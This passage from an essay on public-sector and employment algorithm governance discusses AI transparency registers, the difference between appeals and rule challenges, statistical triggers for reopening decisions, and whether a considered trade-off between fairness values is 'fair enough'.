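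UK central government departments must publish records of their relevant AI tools. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* notes that the mandate alone did not bring immediate action, and counted 59 registered systems when it was written. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, the number had reached 125 by spring 2026, and departments had met a target to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. That target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and relied on departments to identify their own tools. In Australia, ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many federal bodies' mandatory statements are hard to find or uninformative.

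Published records can also go out of date. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes a UK police tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse. Its 2022 record lists 46 risk factors and includes a promise of an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the police had not added the assessment, and only other sources showed that they had put the tool on hold. No outside body verifies the UK records, and there is no penalty for a missing one. A central team reviews each record before publication, but only for completeness and clear language.

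Pi and colleagues compare this with China, where companies need a registration number before they can offer many AI services to the public, and must report changes within ten working days. These rules provide regulation, in Daniels and Sabin's terms, but little publicity, since the public sees little more than a system's name, owner and purpose. The UK has the opposite problem, and an applicant who wants to challenge a decision needs both publicity and regulation.

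Public-sector AI registers generally collect little information about challenges to decisions. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records and found that only the US inventory had a field for appeals. This seems to be an undercount, because the UK template also has one. Even when a register has a field, it may be left blank. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 topics in the comparison, more than any other, but its records were on average only 55 per cent complete.

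### Appeals against a result and challenges to the rule

The UK guidance gives a hypothetical example of a council that uses an algorithm to allocate school places. Parents can appeal, but are likely to succeed only if they show that the council applied its admissions criteria incorrectly. An appeal can therefore help a child whose address the council entered wrongly, but is unlikely to help one who loses a place because the travel-time criterion is unfair, since the council applied that criterion as it intended.

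A person can appeal a result because they think the organisation applied its rule to them incorrectly, or challenge the rule because they think the organisation should not have it. Appeals and challenges need different evidence. One file may be enough to show that a clerk misread a date, but it takes many files to show that a rule disadvantages a group. They also need decision-makers with different powers. A recruiter who hears an appeal can invite one more person to an interview, but usually cannot change the points model.

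A bad rule can therefore stay in place even when many appeals succeed. Suppose the points model misses those 26 qualified people every year because it deducts points for career breaks, and the employer relies on appeals instead of a second reading. Five of the 26 appeal and four succeed. The employer can report that 80 per cent of these appeals succeeded, but 22 people still miss an interview. After five years, only 20 of the 130 people affected have had their decisions corrected. The four who succeed each year also lose their strongest motive to challenge the rule, and they may be the applicants best able to do so.

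The employer can use appeals to find such problems if it records why each one succeeded. If four appeals about career breaks succeed in a year, the employer should report them to whoever can change the model. But a low number of appeals does not show that a rule is fair, because people may not know why they were rejected or may have no time to object. The employer should also check a random sample of rejected applicants who did not appeal. It should let bodies such as the works council challenge the rule on behalf of many people, and give them the results for each group of applicants, which no single applicant has.

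Winning such a challenge may not help anyone the rule has already harmed. If the employer drops the deduction starting with next year's applicants, the people it rejected this year still have no interview. The employer could rerun the corrected model on recent applications and offer a place in the next round to those who would have passed. A benefits office has a stronger reason to reopen past decisions, because a wrong one may have left a family without money.

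### When to reopen a decision

A review date helps catch slow changes, but an organisation should also decide in advance what would make it reopen a decision sooner. One trigger is a gap between groups that exceeds a stated limit. In the UK guidance's school example, the council reconfigures its model if the measure of parity by sex or religion falls below 0.85.

The limit has to allow for chance. The invented employer has accepted a gap of 8 points, since its model misses 26 per cent of qualified people with career breaks and 18 per cent of the others. Suppose it checks 100 qualified applicants from each group every year and reopens the decision if the gap exceeds 10 points. Chance alone would then trigger a review about one year in three, even if the model stayed the same. A limit of 15 points would reduce that to about one year in ten, but if the true gap grew to 20 points, the check would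 miss it nearly one time in four. A larger sample would reduce both needless reviews and missed changes, and the employer has to decide whether that is worth the extra reading.

Another trigger for reopening a decision is a new option that is better than the old one in some respect and worse in none. If a supplier offered a readable model that missed only 20 per cent of qualified people with career breaks and matched the old model in every other respect, the original conflict would be gone. The cost of switching would be the employer's only reason to keep accepting the larger number of mistakes. To find such options, the employer could test the models on the market again each year, using the same applications and measures as before.

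A change of purpose should reopen the decision even if the model and its results stay the same. If the employer starts using the points to choose whom to make redundant, its evidence about finding good applicants and its safeguard, a second reading of rejected CVs, do not apply to the new use. In the UK system, organisations judge for themselves when a change is substantial enough to require updating a record. Listing beforehand which changes reopen a decision is safer, because once a new use is convenient, people will have a motive to call it minor.

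The employer also has to say what happens to the model while it reconsiders. If the old model stays in use, managers who like it can delay the review. If the model stops automatically, the employer needs a fallback and should test it by the same measure, because recruiters reading CVs may have a larger gap than the model. To prevent endless reopening, the employer can require people who challenge a settled decision to bring new evidence or an argument it has not yet answered.

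### Is a considered trade-off fair enough?

Critics may still call a system unfair after an organisation has done all this. Bambauer and Zarsky, two law professors, complain that lawmakers demand accuracy, equality, privacy and transparency without ranking them, and then condemn companies for falling short on one. They imagine a court choosing among three tools that predict whether defendants are dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. The second has equal error rates across groups but makes slightly more mistakes about everybody. The third is as accurate as the first and as even-handed as the second, but needs more sensitive personal data.

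They propose that almost any conscientious and well-considered choice between such tools should count as fair enough, as long as the law has not set a priority between the values and the tool has no needless defect. A defect is needless if the developers could repair it without making the tool significantly worse in another respect. A dominated option would fail this test. The bank's scorecard and its complex model could both pass, so the standard protects the bank from some criticism but does not help it choose between them.

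Such protection makes good practical sense. The employer's record identifies a group that the decision disadvantages and notes the works council's objection. If every such admission became the main evidence in a lawsuit, employers would soon write vaguer records. Bambauer and Zarsky suggest legal "sandboxes", in which companies get protection from legal risk in return for radical transparency. They also want critics to hold human decisions to the same standard, which seems right given how Amsterdam's caseworkers performed.

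But good documentation can make a bad decision harder to challenge. Before its pilot, Smart Check had a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and a deliberately chosen fairness measure, so the trade-off looked well considered on paper. Whether it was fair enough depends on whether its faults were needless. By Bambauer and Zarsky's standard, needless faults include those the city could reasonably have discovered. The low cut-off was probably one of these, because the city could have seen beforehand that its training cases were not typical of ordinary applications. The reversed bias is harder to judge because it appeared only in the pilot.

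Someone outside the organisation, with access to the test data and the rejected options, therefore has to look for needless defects. Bambauer and Zarsky fear that vague government frameworks will become "check-the-box procedures" under which companies can declare almost anything fair. Their own standard carries the same risk if companies judge for themselves whether they have thought hard enough. They mostly leave aside which procedures would lead to good decisions, a question that Daniels and Sabin's conditions help answer. A bank could weigh its two models conscientiously without hearing from a refused applicant. Its choice might be fair enough for a regulator to tolerate, but the applicant would have little reason to accept it as legitimate.

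The standard also gives less protection where courts weigh the values themselves. Under EU discrimination law, a court can still find that an employer's reasons do not justify the harm to a group. A careful record helps the employer explain its choice but does not make the choice lawful.

Regulators could make the standard more demanding by asking for a testable prediction of what a safeguard will achieve. The hypothetical employer expects a recruiter's second reading to find at least six of the 26 qualified people its model misses. If the recruiter finds only one, the safeguard has not worked, however carefully the employer documented it, and the people with career breaks have a reason to ask for the decision to be reopened.
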